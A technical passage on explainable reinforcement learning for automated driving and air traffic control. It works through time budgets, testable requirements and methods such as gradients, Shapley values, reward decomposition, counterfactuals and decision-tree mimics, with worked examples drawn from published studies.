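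The first class is the hardest to fit within the time budget. A car can put a message on a screen within milliseconds, but nobody can read it that fast. When the car brakes for the obstacle 90 m ahead, the message appears after the car has acted, and the driver understands it once the braking is well under way. The message may reassure the driver or discourage them from interfering, but it can't help them decide whether the car should brake.

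An explanation that takes more than a few seconds to understand has to come before the journey or shift. Some evidence suggests that preparation helps. Wu and colleagues report that drivers with more experience of automated driving take over faster, and Rydström and colleagues found that even novices kept their takeover times within safe limits after brief training. These results concern practice in taking over, so they only indirectly support explaining the agent's policy beforehand.

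During the event, an explanation is most useful when an error takes time to become dangerous. Atakishiyev and colleagues describe how researchers at the security company McAfee put a small black sticker on a 35 mph speed limit sign. A Tesla Model S read the sign as 85 mph and accelerated. The test involved a driver assistance system, and nothing in the account suggests that it used reinforcement learning. Atakishiyev and colleagues propose that the car should display "The speed limit is 85 mph, accelerating", so that someone on board can step in. At four words a second, the message takes under two seconds to read. Assuming the car accelerates at 2 m/s², it reaches about 48 mph after three seconds and 85 mph after about 11. The driver therefore has time to act, and can spot the mistake by checking the message against the road. The proposal is a thought experiment, though, and a driver might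 not be looking at the display.

The sign example also shows what to leave out. Vouros warns against lengthy explanations in an emergency, and the person he describes already knows the details of the problem. The controller in the head-on example can see both aircraft on the radar screen, so an explanation that begins by describing them wastes time. It would be more useful to give a fact the controller might have missed, such as "level below occupied" beside a suggested turn. Vouros recommends selecting the most important causes, especially those that interest the operator. A controller with seven minutes left could ask for more detail, but five seconds would leave time for the instruction at most.

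After the event, the time available for the decision no longer limits the explanation. Atakishiyev and colleagues discuss the "Molly problem", in which an empty self-driving car hits a girl crossing the road and nobody sees it happen. They argue that only an accurate log of the car's actions and the explanations for them could show what went wrong.

### Requirements that can be tested

With a time budget, a developer can turn the general goal that the system should explain itself into requirements that can be tested before anyone uses the system. The six requirements below do not depend on how the agent was trained.

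| Requirement | Test |
|---|---|
| A limit on the worst-case computing time | Run the busiest scenes on the hardware used in service and record the slowest result as well as the average |
| Few items | Time people reading the display while they do their normal work |
| Stability between updates | Shift the positions slightly and count how often the stated reason changes while the action stays the same |
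| Faithfulness | Remove the stated cause in a simulator and see whether the action changes |
| Known behaviour when the explanation is late | Delay the explanation on purpose and check that the warning and the safe action still happen on time |
| A record for later review | Give an investigator only the log and ask for a reconstruction of the decision |

An average computing time can understate how long an explanation takes in crowded scenes, when people have the least time to spare. Some methods are slowest in these scenes because they run the agent again for every nearby vehicle or aircraft. In the air example, an explanation that takes more than 30 seconds describes positions that newer data have already replaced. In those 30 seconds, the two aircraft get 7.5 nautical miles closer, which is more than the minimum separation.

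An explanation should contain only as many items as a slow reader has time to read, because one designed for the average driver leaves too little time for a driver who takes five seconds to respond. In Valle and colleagues' trials, air traffic controllers wanted only a few fields and a single default solution.

An explanation's stability can conflict with its faithfulness. An agent that chooses an action ten times a second makes about 11 choices in the 1.1 seconds of the road example, and a driver could not follow a display that changed with each one. Keeping the first reason on the screen makes the display easier to follow, but that reason may no longer be true. One solution is to explain the whole manoeuvre instead of each action, and to change the message only when the reason for the manoeuvre changes.

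The faithfulness test that would expose a false explanation of the weaving aircraft can also miss a real cause. If a car is braking for both a cyclist and a red light, removing only the cyclist doesn't change the braking, although the cyclist may have been a genuine reason for it. The developer therefore has to remove the causes together as well as separately.

A system must not delay a safe action because its explanation is late. UNECE's lane keeping rules apply the same principle to a late driver. If nobody takes over during the transition, the car performs a manoeuvre that minimises the risk. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that follows vehicle rules, lists a proposal of 1 October 2026 from Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council that would make automated driving systems do something similar when the time for a handover runs out. The system would also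 have to tell the user promptly why it had ended the handover. However, Wu and colleagues point out that many cars carrying out such manoeuvres at once could cause congestion or accidents.

How far back the record has to go depends on how quickly events unfold. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reported that the UN's vehicle forum adopted its first global rules for automated driving systems in June 2026. A correction to the draft, dated 16 April and listed in *ADS* (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026), made storing images from the seven seconds before and after a triggering event mandatory. In the Tempe collision, seven seconds would have just covered the time from the first detection of the pedestrian to the impact. For the two aircraft, the last seven seconds would miss the warning, the explanation, the instruction and the readback. An air traffic record has to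 begin when the system first flags the conflict, and it should include what the controller saw and when.

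## Explaining a single decision

A person who questions an agent's action usually wants to know which part of the situation led to it, what reward it was expected to bring, or what would have made the agent act differently. Researchers have a method for answering each question, but every method can produce a clear, plausible answer that is false, and some take far longer to run than a driver or controller can wait.

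### Gradients

One group of methods scores each input, meaning each number the agent observes, by its influence on the decision. The fastest of them takes the current state s and computes the gradient of the highest Q-value:

importance of input i = |∂Q_max / ∂sᵢ|

This is the rate at which the highest Q-value would change if only input i changed slightly. If moving an aircraft one nautical mile closer to a closed zone would lower the highest Q-value by 8, the distance to the zone scores 8. A single backward pass through the network, the same calculation that training uses, scores all the inputs. The backward pass takes roughly twice as long as running the network forwards, so a network that needs 0.1 milliseconds to choose an action needs about 0.3 milliseconds to choose it and score its inputs. The result is a bar chart or, for an agent that works from images, a saliency map like those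 in Rudin's husky example.

The bars are easy to misread. One score is per nautical mile and another per degree, so their relative heights depend on the units. Measuring the distance in kilometres would cut its score from 8 to 4.3 without any change in the agent. The gradient also measures only the effect of very small changes. If the Q-value is flat outside a closed zone and drops steeply at its edge, the zone gets a score of zero when the aircraft is one mile away, even though it is the main danger.

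An input may also score high without affecting the choice of action. Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, point out that a Q-value combines the value of the situation with the value of the action. If a closer zone would lower the Q-values of turning left and of holding course by 8 each, the zone scores 8 but does not affect the choice between them. To explain that choice, a developer should take the gradient of the difference, Q(left) − Q(hold), which is zero here.

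### A no-fly zone that never moved

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Assisting Air Traffic Controllers* (Mehmeti, Gigante and Venticinque, 2025) tries the gradient on a task much like the closed-zone example. An agent steers one aircraft from the top to the bottom of a square 40 nautical miles wide, with a circular no-fly zone of radius 5 miles in the middle. At each step it turns the aircraft 5 degrees left or right, or keeps its heading. The agent loses 200 points for entering the zone, 50 for touching the edge of the square and 2 for each step that takes the aircraft further from the target, and earns up to 200 for arriving in the right place. Its network has six inputs: the aircraft's two position coordinates, its distance from the target, its heading, and the two coordinates of the zone's centre.

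Mehmeti and colleagues plotted the gradients for one successful flight of about 315 steps. In the first 140 steps, the zone's coordinates and the distance from the target both had substantial scores. The scores for the zone's coordinates peaked between steps 150 and 200, while the aircraft was passing the zone, and after that the distance from the target dominated. They concluded that the agent had shifted its priority from safety to reaching its goal, and a controller looking at the same plot would probably agree.

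But in the set-up they describe, the centre of the zone is always at (20, 20), so the agent never experienced a zone anywhere else. Each neuron in the first layer adds up its weighted inputs and a constant. The part of that sum that never changes is

20w₁ + 20w₂ + b,

where w₁ and w₂ are the weights on the zone's coordinates and b is the constant. Any weights that give the same total produce exactly the same flights. The gradient, however, depends on w₁ and w₂ individually, and therefore partly on the random values they had before training. A peak near the zone may show only that the Q-values there are sensitive to almost any change. The agent could avoid this zone just as well without the two inputs, because its own position is enough to locate a zone that never moves.

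The distance from the target has a related problem. The aircraft's position determines this distance, so at the point (20, 30) it can only be 30 miles. But the gradient is computed as if the distance could become 29 while the aircraft stayed where it was. The split of influence between position and distance is therefore partly arbitrary.

A developer could test this interpretation in simulation by moving the zone 10 miles to one side, updating its coordinates and checking whether the agent flies around the new location. An agent trained with a fixed zone might still fly around the old location, even though it is now empty. Mehmeti and colleagues call their saliency map a preliminary approach and report no test of this kind.

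### Tests of saliency maps

Atrey, Clary and Jensen did run such tests on agents that play Atari games, in *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019). In the maze game Amidar, the maps appeared to highlight enemies more strongly when they were close to the player, which suggested that the agent had learned to watch for nearby enemies. Over 1,000 frames, however, they found no consistent relationship between an enemy's distance and how strongly it was highlighted. They then moved the enemies closer and further away, and the highlighting hardly changed. Mehmeti and colleagues' conclusion rests on the same kind of pattern, a score that seems to rise as a danger approaches.

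In another test, Atrey and colleagues altered the on-screen score, which the maps also highlighted. The agent played worse, by an amount that depended on the alteration, but the highlighting over time stayed almost the same, so the maps did not reveal that the change had damaged the agent's play. Gradient maps and two other types gave similar results. Atrey and colleagues also collected 46 claims about agents from earlier papers that had used saliency maps as evidence, and only three had any further experimental support.

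These agents worked from images, so the results may not carry over to an agent with six numerical inputs. But the tests would be easier to run on such an agent because a developer can change each number directly.

Huber and colleagues used two tests that don't require anyone to interpret the map. One replaces the network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer, starting from the output. If the map stays the same, it can't reflect what the agent learned. They tested five methods, including LIME, which fits a simple model around a single decision. LIME's maps remained very similar on one of three measures. The other test hides the whole image and gradually uncovers it, starting with the pixels that the map ranks highest. If the ranking is right, the agent's preference for its original action should return quickly. For an aircraft agent, the developer could reveal one input at a time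 instead.

All five methods are slow because they hide parts of the image and run the agent again. Huber and colleagues allowed up to three seconds for each map, nearly three times the 1.1 seconds available in the motorway example. Their tests and those of Atrey and colleagues are several years old, but *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still describes saliency maps for such agents as primarily an exploratory tool. A developer can use them to decide what to test next, but they are not reliable enough for a driver or controller to act on.

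### Shapley values

Shapley values measure how much each input contributes to the agent's output, not just the effect of changing that input slightly. They come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings fairly among its members. Here the members are the inputs, and the winnings are the difference that knowing them makes to the output.

Suppose an agent observes only its distance from a closed zone and its heading. Across all situations, it turns left 20% of the time. It turns left in 50% of the situations with the current distance and in 30% of those with the current heading. In the current situation, it turns left with 90% probability. How much each input adds to the probability of a left turn depends on which input becomes known first, so its Shapley value is the average of what it adds in the two orders.

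| Order | Added by distance | Added by heading |
|---|---|---|
| Distance first | 0.50 − 0.20 = 0.30 | 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40 |
| Heading first | 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60 | 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10 |
| Shapley value | 0.45 | 0.25 |

The two values add up to 0.70, exactly the difference between 90% and 20%. With n inputs, the Shapley value of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [|C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n!] × [f(C ∪ {i}) − f(C)].

The sum runs over every set C of the other inputs. |C| is the number of inputs in C, and f(C) is the agent's average output when only those inputs are known. The first bracket is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly the inputs in C come before i.

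*Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (Beechey and Şimşek, 2025) distinguishes three outputs that a developer can explain with Shapley values: the probability of an action, the reward the agent later collects, and the reward it predicts. Only the first directly concerns why the agent chose a particular action, such as turning left. Explaining that probability also avoids the confusion that Huber and colleagues found in Q-values.

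Each additional input doubles the number of sets, so twenty inputs form 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, sets. Evaluating them one after another at 0.1 milliseconds each takes about 105 seconds. Developers can shorten this time in several ways.

| Method, 20 inputs | Evaluations | Time at 0.1 ms each |
|---|---|---|
| Exact Shapley values | 1,048,576 | 105 seconds |
| 1,000 random orders | About 19,000 | 1.9 seconds |
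| Inputs combined into five groups | 32 | 3.2 milliseconds |
| A second network that predicts the values | 1 | 0.1 milliseconds, after training |

These times assume that one evaluation is enough to find f(C), but f(C) is an average over situations that share the known inputs. With 100 situations for each set, the exact calculation takes almost three hours, and using random orders takes over three minutes. Hardware that evaluates many cases at once would shorten both times considerably. Measured times would be better than these estimates, but the published ones are hard to apply. *Explainable by Design* (2025) cites delays of 150 to 350 milliseconds for LIME and for SHAP, a widely used method based on Shapley values, but it takes the figure from another source and does not give the number of inputs.

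Sampling random orders is the simplest approximation. Its error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of orders sampled, so halving the error takes four times as long. Several inputs often describe the same object, so the developer can also group them. For example, if four of the 20 inputs give one aircraft's position and velocity, the developer can treat them as a single input. The explanation is then less detailed, but it refers to an aircraft that a controller can see on the radar display.

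Training networks to predict the Shapley values moves nearly all the computation to before the journey or shift. Beechey and Şimşek's method, FastSVERL, first trains a network to estimate f(C) for any set of inputs. It then trains another to predict all the Shapley values in one pass, and finally adjusts them so that they add up to the right total. They tested it on a small version of the code-breaking game Mastermind, with eight inputs and 53 states, for which they could calculate the exact values. The mean squared error fell below 0.01, which means a typical error of less than 0.1. Even so, errors close to 0.1 in both values could erase the gap between 0.45 and 0.25 in the example above.

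In larger versions of the game, with 24 to 36 inputs, the first network needed 1.1 to 1.3 million training updates and the second 0.7 to 0.8 million, with no clear increase as the number of inputs grew. No exact values exist for these games, so the second network's low training error shows only that its outputs are close to those of the first. The explanations also go out of date if the agent keeps learning. In the small game, their error stayed fairly low throughout only when the explanation networks received at least ten updates for each update of the agent. Beechey and Şimşek tested neither driving nor air traffic agents, and they say user studies are still needed.

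Shapley values would contradict the gradient for Mehmeti and colleagues' fixed zone. Knowing a coordinate that is always 20 doesn't change any average, so both of the zone's coordinates would score exactly zero throughout the flight, even where the gradient peaked. The zone still had an influence, because the 200-point penalty shaped the policy during training, but methods that score inputs do not cover what the agent learned from its rewards.

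### Splitting the reward

Reward decomposition does cover it. The designer keeps the parts of the reward separate, for example safety and efficiency, and trains the agent to predict each of them. The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, so the parts add up to the usual Q-value:

Q(s, a) = Q_safety(s, a) + Q_efficiency(s, a)

Suppose an agent has to decide whether to turn an aircraft that is heading towards another.

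| Action | Safety | Efficiency | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep heading | −40 | −2 | −42 |
| Turn | −5 | −12 | −17 |
| Advantage of turning | +35 | −10 | +25 |

Turning scores 25 points higher overall because it gains 35 for safety and loses 10 for delay. A display could shorten this to "Turn: safer, some delay", which a controller can read in little more than a second. Computing the explanation takes one network run for each part of the reward, so even a driver would not have to wait.

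Before the agent is in use, the designer has to do the extra work of recording each part of the reward separately and training a prediction for it. A developer can also do this for a finished agent by keeping its policy fixed and training the separate predictions on further simulated journeys. Carvell and colleagues' route-following agent, which has no Q-values for its actions, would need this step.

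With the reward split into parts, the controller in the closed-zone example could tell whether the γ = 0.5 aircraft was waiting to turn or had not detected the zone. The table below gives the expected reward for holding course in each case.

| Part of the reward | Waiting to turn | Zone not registered |
|---|---|---|
| Entering the zone | 0 | 0 |
| Minutes off the route | −0.98 | 0 |
| Rejoining the route | +0.08 | 0 |
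| Total | −0.91 | 0 |

An agent that will turn and an agent that never learned about the zone both expect no penalty for entering it, so the row for the zone does not distinguish them. The −0.98 for a detour indicates that the first agent will turn. The second expects to fly straight on without a penalty, but the actual penalty, discounted over three minutes, would be −12.5. Reward decomposition shows what an agent expects, which can be wrong. A display that showed only a safety score would therefore hide the most dangerous case, an agent that expects no penalty and flies into the zone.

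### A free-flight controller with two networks

In *Explainable and Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Air Mobility*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2022) built this separation into an agent for free flight, in which an aircraft chooses its own route. The agent flies one aircraft through a simulated two-dimensional airspace where the other aircraft follow fixed routes at constant speeds. It has 20 inputs: the positions and velocities of the three nearest aircraft, its own position, velocity, speed and heading, and the position of its target. It has nine possible actions, each combining a change in heading (left, right or none) with a change in speed (faster, slower or none).

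One network learns the safety reward, which is −1 for a collision and −0.5 for a conflict. The other learns the goal reward, which is +1 for reaching the target and −0.0001 for every step on the way. The agent rejects any action whose safety Q-value is below a threshold, then takes the remaining action with the highest sum of the two networks' Q-values.

Wang and colleagues compared this agent with one that had the same inputs but a single network. They ran 500 simulated cases with five other aircraft and 500 with ten.

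| Agent | Other aircraft | Collision rate | Average steps | Did not arrive in 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 5 | 7.0% | 214 | 0.2% |
| Two networks | 5 | 0.6% | 321 | 2.6% |
| One network | 10 | 11.8% | 217 | 0.0% |
| Two networks | 10 | 2.0% | 316 | 1.8% |

The two-network agent had far fewer collisions but took about 50% longer. The separation alone should not cause this difference, because two accurate parts add up to the same total and lead to the same action. Much of the improvement probably comes from the threshold, although separate networks may also be easier to train. A collision rate of 2.0% is still far too high for use, even in a deliberately simple simulation.

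The threshold also makes the agent's decisions harder to explain. Suppose keeping the heading scored −12 for safety and −2 for efficiency, and turning scored −5 and −12. Keeping the heading would have the higher total, −14 against −17. Wang and colleagues set the threshold at the average safety score of all the actions. With only these two actions, the average is −8.5, so the agent rejects keeping the heading and turns. An explanation that gave only the turn's differences, +7 for safety and −10 for efficiency, would make the turn look like the wrong choice, so it also has to include the fact that keeping the heading fell below the safety threshold.

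A cutoff set at the average also excludes some actions even when all of them are very safe, unless their safety values are identical. In almost empty airspace, tiny errors in those values could therefore determine which actions the agent may take.

To show that people could understand the agent, Wang and colleagues displayed its values in two situations. In the first, the other aircraft were far away and all nine actions had similar safety values, so the goal network's values decided the action. In the second, another aircraft was close. The goal network gave higher values to speeding up and turning left, while the safety network gave higher values to turning right. The agent sped up and kept its heading, a compromise that a single Q-value would have hidden.

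The safety network's values rank the two situations correctly, but a controller could not treat them as measurements of risk. The network gave the first situation a value of 0.1352 and the second −0.0013, and Wang and colleagues call these values an accurate measure of safety. But every safety reward they list is negative, so an accurate prediction could never be above zero. Read literally, −0.0013 also means almost no expected danger in the second situation, which they chose as an example of danger.

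The two parts also have to be based on the same future actions. If the safety network's estimate were based on the agent always taking the safest action from then on, and the goal network's estimate on it always taking the fastest, the sum would be too optimistic, because no aircraft can follow both policies. It is unclear from Wang and colleagues' published training rule which future actions the estimates are based on.

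A safety score also does not show which aircraft poses the danger. A developer could find out by calculating Shapley values for the safety score alone. Wang and colleagues' 20 inputs fall into five groups, one for each of the three neighbours, one for the agent's own aircraft and one for the target, so the calculation would need only 32 sets of groups. The explanation could then read "Turn: safer, because of" followed by a call sign.

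Separate safety values also carry a security risk. Wang and colleagues simulated an attacker who slightly altered the agent's inputs. The attacker used the safety values to pick the steps where the choice of action mattered most, and interfering in a quarter of the steps raised the collision rate as much as interfering in all of them. Wang and colleagues recommend making such an agent transparent enough to explain but concealing its internal design when it is in use.

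### The smallest change that alters the action

A controller may also ask what would have to be different for the agent to keep its heading. The answer is a counterfactual explanation, which describes the smallest change in the situation that leads to a different action. To compute one, a developer chooses the alternative action a′ and searches for the state s′ that

minimises d(s, s′), subject to π(s′) = a′,

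where π is the agent's policy and d measures how far s′ is from the current state s.

In the example above, turning had an advantage of 25 points. Suppose each extra nautical mile between the two flight paths reduces that advantage by 10. The agent would keep its heading if the other aircraft passed just over 2.5 miles further away. Suppose 700 feet of extra vertical distance would also make it keep its heading. To compare miles with feet, the developer needs a common scale, such as the required separation. The sideways change is about half of the required 5 miles and the vertical change is 70% of the required 1,000 feet, so the explanation should use the sideways change, which is smaller.

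Gajcin and Dusparic (2022) warn in *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* that counterfactuals with unrealistic changes can waste people's time and erode their trust. Such changes are easy to produce by accident. For example, Wang and colleagues' agent receives its speed as one input and the two components of its velocity as others. If a search lowers the speed input from 450 to 400 knots but leaves the velocity inputs unchanged, the speed no longer matches the velocity, which is impossible for a real aircraft. The network still chooses an action for these inputs, but that action doesn't show what it would do in any real flight.

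A safer method is to change the aircraft's state in the simulator, recalculate all the inputs and then run the agent. Atrey and colleagues followed the same principle when they moved enemies within the game instead of repainting pixels. The developer must also check that the new situation could occur. An airliner may be unable to fly 100 knots slower at its cruising height, and a controller would not normally assign a level 700 feet below the current one. In driving, a cyclist could be moved a metre to the right unless a parked car already occupies that space.

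Trying ten values for each of 20 inputs, one input at a time, takes 200 runs of the agent, or 20 milliseconds. Changing two inputs at a time takes 19,000 runs, or 1.9 seconds. If the simulator needs 50 milliseconds to construct each new situation, even the one-input search takes ten seconds. A controller with seven minutes can wait that long, but a driver cannot. The driver would also need more than three seconds to read "If the cyclist were a metre further right, the car would not brake."

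The driver and the controller also use the answer differently. The driver can only use it to judge whether the car is reacting to the right thing, since the driver cannot move the cyclist. The controller can turn the other aircraft, so the counterfactual may offer a second way to resolve the conflict.

If the developer reruns the agent in the changed situation, the counterfactual is certain to be true of that agent, whereas no saliency map can guarantee this. The counterfactual can still mislead when two actions have almost equal Q-values, because changing the heading by a tenth of a degree may be enough to switch between them. It then shows that the decision was close, but not why the agent turned. Reporting the difference between the Q-values alongside the counterfactual would reveal such cases.

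Gajcin and Dusparic found few counterfactual methods for reinforcement learning and argue that methods for image or loan decisions do not transfer directly. A loan decision depends only on the application, but an agent's action also depends on its goals and on what it will do next. The smallest change that would lead to a different action might therefore be a different goal in the same situation. Saulières, whose survey covers more than 250 papers, also describes counterfactual explanations as under-represented.

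### Tracing a decision to past mistakes

A counterfactual can also change what happened to the agent in training instead of what it observes now. Irfan, Khatim and Arief (2026), in *D'BEAST*, asked whether a driving agent would still choose the same action if it had never made certain mistakes. Their agent drove in CARLA, a driving simulator, and chose one of nine combinations of steering, throttle and brake every 0.2 seconds. It stored its Q-values in a table, without a neural network, and updated them with the standard rule

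Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)].

After each action, the rule moves the stored value a fraction α (the step size) of the way towards the reward r plus the discounted value of the best next action.

Irfan and colleagues logged every update, so they could reproduce the trained agent exactly by repeating the updates in order from the same starting table. They could then see how the finished agent would have differed by omitting bad experiences, such as collisions, leaving the road or failing to give way to a pedestrian. In a second version, they kept these experiences but removed the penalties. This shows whether the agent learned from the event itself or from its penalty.

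The hardest task was a 232-metre circuit with four right turns, a parked vehicle and a pedestrian. The trained agent completed it from 33 of 40 starting positions. A version trained without the bad experiences and a version trained with them but without their penalties both failed from all 40. But on a straight road, a single turn and a road with a parked vehicle, the three versions differed by at most two starts out of 40.

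To explain a single decision, Irfan and colleagues looked at the two seconds before one of the altered agents failed and picked the last point at which the trained agent would have acted differently. They then searched for the smallest group of bad experiences behind that difference. In one case, the trained agent chose to steer left and brake, while the altered agent drove straight on with the throttle open and left the road. They traced the trained agent's choice to episode 435 of its training, in which driving straight on from the same state had taken it off the road.

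| Version of the log | Advantage of left and brake |
|---|---|
| Complete | +6.14 |
| Episode 435 event kept, penalty removed | +0.48 |
| Episode 435 event left out | −1.49 |

The penalty accounts for 5.66 points of the 7.63-point difference, and the rest of the experience accounts for 1.97. An importance score or a split reward would not give a developer a record like this to inspect.

Irfan and colleagues examined 47 decisions in this way. Removing a small group of bad experiences, or their penalties, made the trained agent switch to the failing agent's action in 46 of them, and a single experience was enough in 25. Removing the same number of unrelated bad experiences never changed the choice. But in 6 of the 26 decisions where the agent had ordinary experience of the rejected action in the same state, removing that experience also changed the choice.

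They also tested whether the explained decisions affected the drive. In nine valid runs, they let the failing agent drive up to the decision and then handed control to the trained agent, which reached the goal in three. In the other six, the decision came only 0.2 to 0.8 seconds before the car left the road, too late to recover. When the explaining experiences were removed from the trained agent's training, it failed in all nine runs.

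Some of these findings may reflect how little the agent's best actions differed in estimated value. In the hardest task, the median difference between its two highest Q-values was only 0.009, so one experience could easily change a decision. The trained agent had passed through the explained state in only 38 of the 140 cases from which the 47 decisions came, so many of the explanations concern situations it would not normally reach. Irfan and colleagues also trained each stage only once. Editing a log also does not show what a new training run would produce, because an agent with different experiences would have explored differently.

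The method needs the starting table and the complete log. The last part of the hardest task alone produced 344,627 updates, about 22% of them bad experiences. Irfan and colleagues do not report computing times, but they had to replay the whole log for each group they tested. If each update took a microsecond, one replay would take about a third of a second. Searching 100 groups would then take just over half a minute, which is too slow for a driver but fast enough for a developer or an accident investigator.

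Extending this to deep reinforcement learning is much harder. An update to a table changes only the value of one action in one state, but every update to a neural network changes weights that affect many other states, so a single event influences the whole policy. Irfan and colleagues expect deep agents to need approximate methods, and suggest checking those methods against their exact results for tables.

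## Simpler models that imitate the agent

An explanation of one decision gives a controller little idea of how the agent will act in the next. A developer can provide an overview of the whole policy by training a simpler model, such as a decision tree, to make the same choices as the agent. The tree has to be small enough for people to read and still match the agent in the rare situations that matter most.

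### From recorded choices to a tree

The developer first runs the trained agent in a simulator and records each situation with the action the agent chose. Suppose the agent turned left in 40 of 100 records from the closed-zone task and held course in the other 60. A tree without tests gives the same answer every time, so its best answer is "hold course", which matches the agent 60% of the time. The fitting program then tries many tests and keeps the one that best separates the two actions.

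| Is the zone less than 20 miles away? | Agent turned left | Agent held course | Tree's action | Matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 38 | 7 | Turn left | 38 |
| No | 2 | 53 | Hold course | 53 |

This test raises the match to 91%. A second test could split the 45 nearby aircraft by whether their current heading leads into the zone. If that picked out the seven that held course, the match would rise to 98%. The program keeps adding tests until the tree reaches a size limit. Fidelity is the share of situations in which the tree and the agent choose the same action. The developer should measure it on new situations, because a large tree can memorise the ones used to build it.

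A tree fitted only to records of the agent's own flights has no examples of situations the agent avoids. If the agent always turns early, no record shows an aircraft two miles from the zone, but a tree that turns slightly late will take one there. *MAVIPER* (2022), a method for training decision trees for several agents, cites a standard remedy by Ross and colleagues. The developer lets the tree fly the aircraft, finds what the agent would have done at each step, adds those actions to the records and fits the tree again. After a few rounds, the records cover the situations that the tree's own mistakes lead to. The agent's actions may be poor in those situations, though, if it rarely met them in training.

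### Copying, distilling and training directly

Vouros distinguishes two ways of using a trained agent to build a readable model. Mimicking uses recorded situations, actions and rewards, and the values the agent assigns to its options, without looking inside the network. Distillation converts the internal parts of the network into a readable model. An assessor who can run the agent but can't inspect its network could therefore mimic it but not distil it. Vouros admits that other writers don't separate the two clearly.

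The agent's action values help in fitting a simpler model to imitate it, because the fitting program can give more weight to situations where a mistake would lose more value. In the closed-zone table with γ = 0.9, turning left was worth 1.81 and holding course 0.57, so a tree that wrongly held course would lose 1.24. Where two actions are nearly equal in value, the wrong choice loses almost nothing.

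A developer can also train a readable policy, such as a decision tree, directly on the reward instead of copying another model. Hickling, Zenati and colleagues (2022), in *Explainability in Deep Reinforcement Learning, a Review into Current Methods and Applications*, call the explanations from such a model intrinsic, as opposed to post-hoc explanations of a model that is already trained. Training a tree this way is awkward because moving a threshold from 20 miles to 20.1 usually changes no action, so the training program can't measure whether the move helped. Vouros warns that training the tree alongside a network can also be unstable, because the tree has to follow a target that keeps changing.

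### Soft decision trees for aircraft separation

A soft decision tree avoids the problem with thresholds by making each test gradual. It multiplies every input by a weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability of taking the left branch:

p(left) = σ(β × Σ wᵢsᵢ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

Here sᵢ is an input, wᵢ is its weight, and β sets how sharp the test is. If the weighted sum is 0.2, the probability is 55% with β = 1, 88% with β = 10 and almost 100% with β = 50. Small changes in the weights now change the probability slightly, so a program can improve the weights step by step. Each leaf of the tree holds fixed probabilities for the possible actions.

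Guo, Zhou and Wei (2022), in *Exploring online and offline explainability in deep reinforcement learning*, fitted soft trees to two agents, D2MAV-A and D2MAV-NC, that keep aircraft apart in the air traffic simulator BlueSky. Every 12 seconds, the agent for each aircraft makes it speed up, slow down or keep its speed, but can't change its heading or level. The reward penalises getting too close to other aircraft and, to discourage needless instructions, changing speed. Guo and colleagues call their method distillation, but by Vouros's definition it is mimicking, because they trained the trees only on recorded situations and actions.

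They measured fidelity over 100 simulated episodes in each of two busy layouts of crossing routes, A and B. The table gives their results for D2MAV-NC in layout A, comparing soft trees with ordinary trees, which test one input at a time. The reading times are estimates for the ordinary tree, assuming four words per test and a reading speed of four words a second.

| Depth | Tests in whole tree | Ordinary tree, fidelity | Soft tree, fidelity | Time to read one decision | Time to read whole tree |
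|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 42.9% | 46.6% | 1 s | 1 s |
| 2 | 3 | 72.6% | 87.8% | 2 s | 3 s |
| 3 | 7 | 76.6% | 90.8% | 3 s | 7 s |
| 6 | 63 | 85.8% | 95.8% | 6 s | 63 s |

Most of the gain comes by depth three. Beyond that, each extra point of fidelity requires much more reading. D2MAV-A was harder to copy. In the same layout, its soft tree reached 76.3% at depth two and only 78.2% at depth six.

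Guo and colleagues compare these figures with random guessing among three actions, which would match the agent's choice 33.3% of the time. This baseline is too easy to beat. In layout B, a soft tree with a single test matched D2MAV-NC in 88.9% of situations. Such a tree can give at most two different actions, so the agent must have chosen one of the same two actions in at least 88.9% of situations. A tree that always gave the agent's most common action would be a fairer comparison.

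The soft trees' higher fidelity also makes them harder to read. Each test combines up to 42 numbers, seven for each of six aircraft, so a decision at depth three involves as many as 126 weights. Guo and colleagues therefore designed a simpler display for controllers and pilots that highlights only the input with the largest weight in each test. In their example, an aircraft slows down near a crossing, and the display highlights its distance from its destination, another aircraft's distance from its own destination, and the first aircraft's distance from its nearest neighbour.

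A controller could read three such items within 12 seconds, but they may not be the reasons for the decision. The weights are fixed once training ends, so the display highlights the same input for the first test in every situation. A tree of depth three has four routes through its tests, so the display can show only four different sets of factors, whatever the traffic. The input with the largest weight also may not have the largest effect. Suppose the distance from the destination has a weight of 2 and a current value of 0.1 after scaling, while the distance to the nearest aircraft has a weight of 1.2 and a value of −2.5. They contribute 0.2 and −3.0 to the sum. The display would highlight the distance from the destination, although the distance to the nearest aircraft determined which branch the tree took. Multiplying each weight by the input's current value would correct this.

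Guo and colleagues also looked for simple rules in the agent's behaviour. They examined four pairs of aircraft approaching the same crossing at one moment in the simulation. In three pairs, the aircraft closer to the crossing sped up and the other held its speed or slowed down. In the fourth, both sped up, apparently because one had other traffic close by. The rule "the closer aircraft goes first" takes about a second and a half to read and is much easier to remember than a tree, but it fails in the most crowded of the four cases.

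### High fidelity that hides the conflicts

Suppose a tree agrees with the agent in all 9,900 ordinary situations in a test but in only 40 of 100 conflicts. Its fidelity is 99.4% overall and 40% in conflicts. A controller who trusted the overall figure would be misled in 60 of the 100 conflicts, which are the situations where the explanation matters.

Guo and colleagues averaged fidelity over all situations and gave no separate figure for conflicts. Their best result, 97.67% for D2MAV-NC in layout B, means the tree and the agent disagree in 2.33% of situations. If conflicts made up 2% of the situations, the tree could disagree with the agent in every conflict and still score 97.67%. The actual tree may do far better in conflicts, but readers can't tell from the average.

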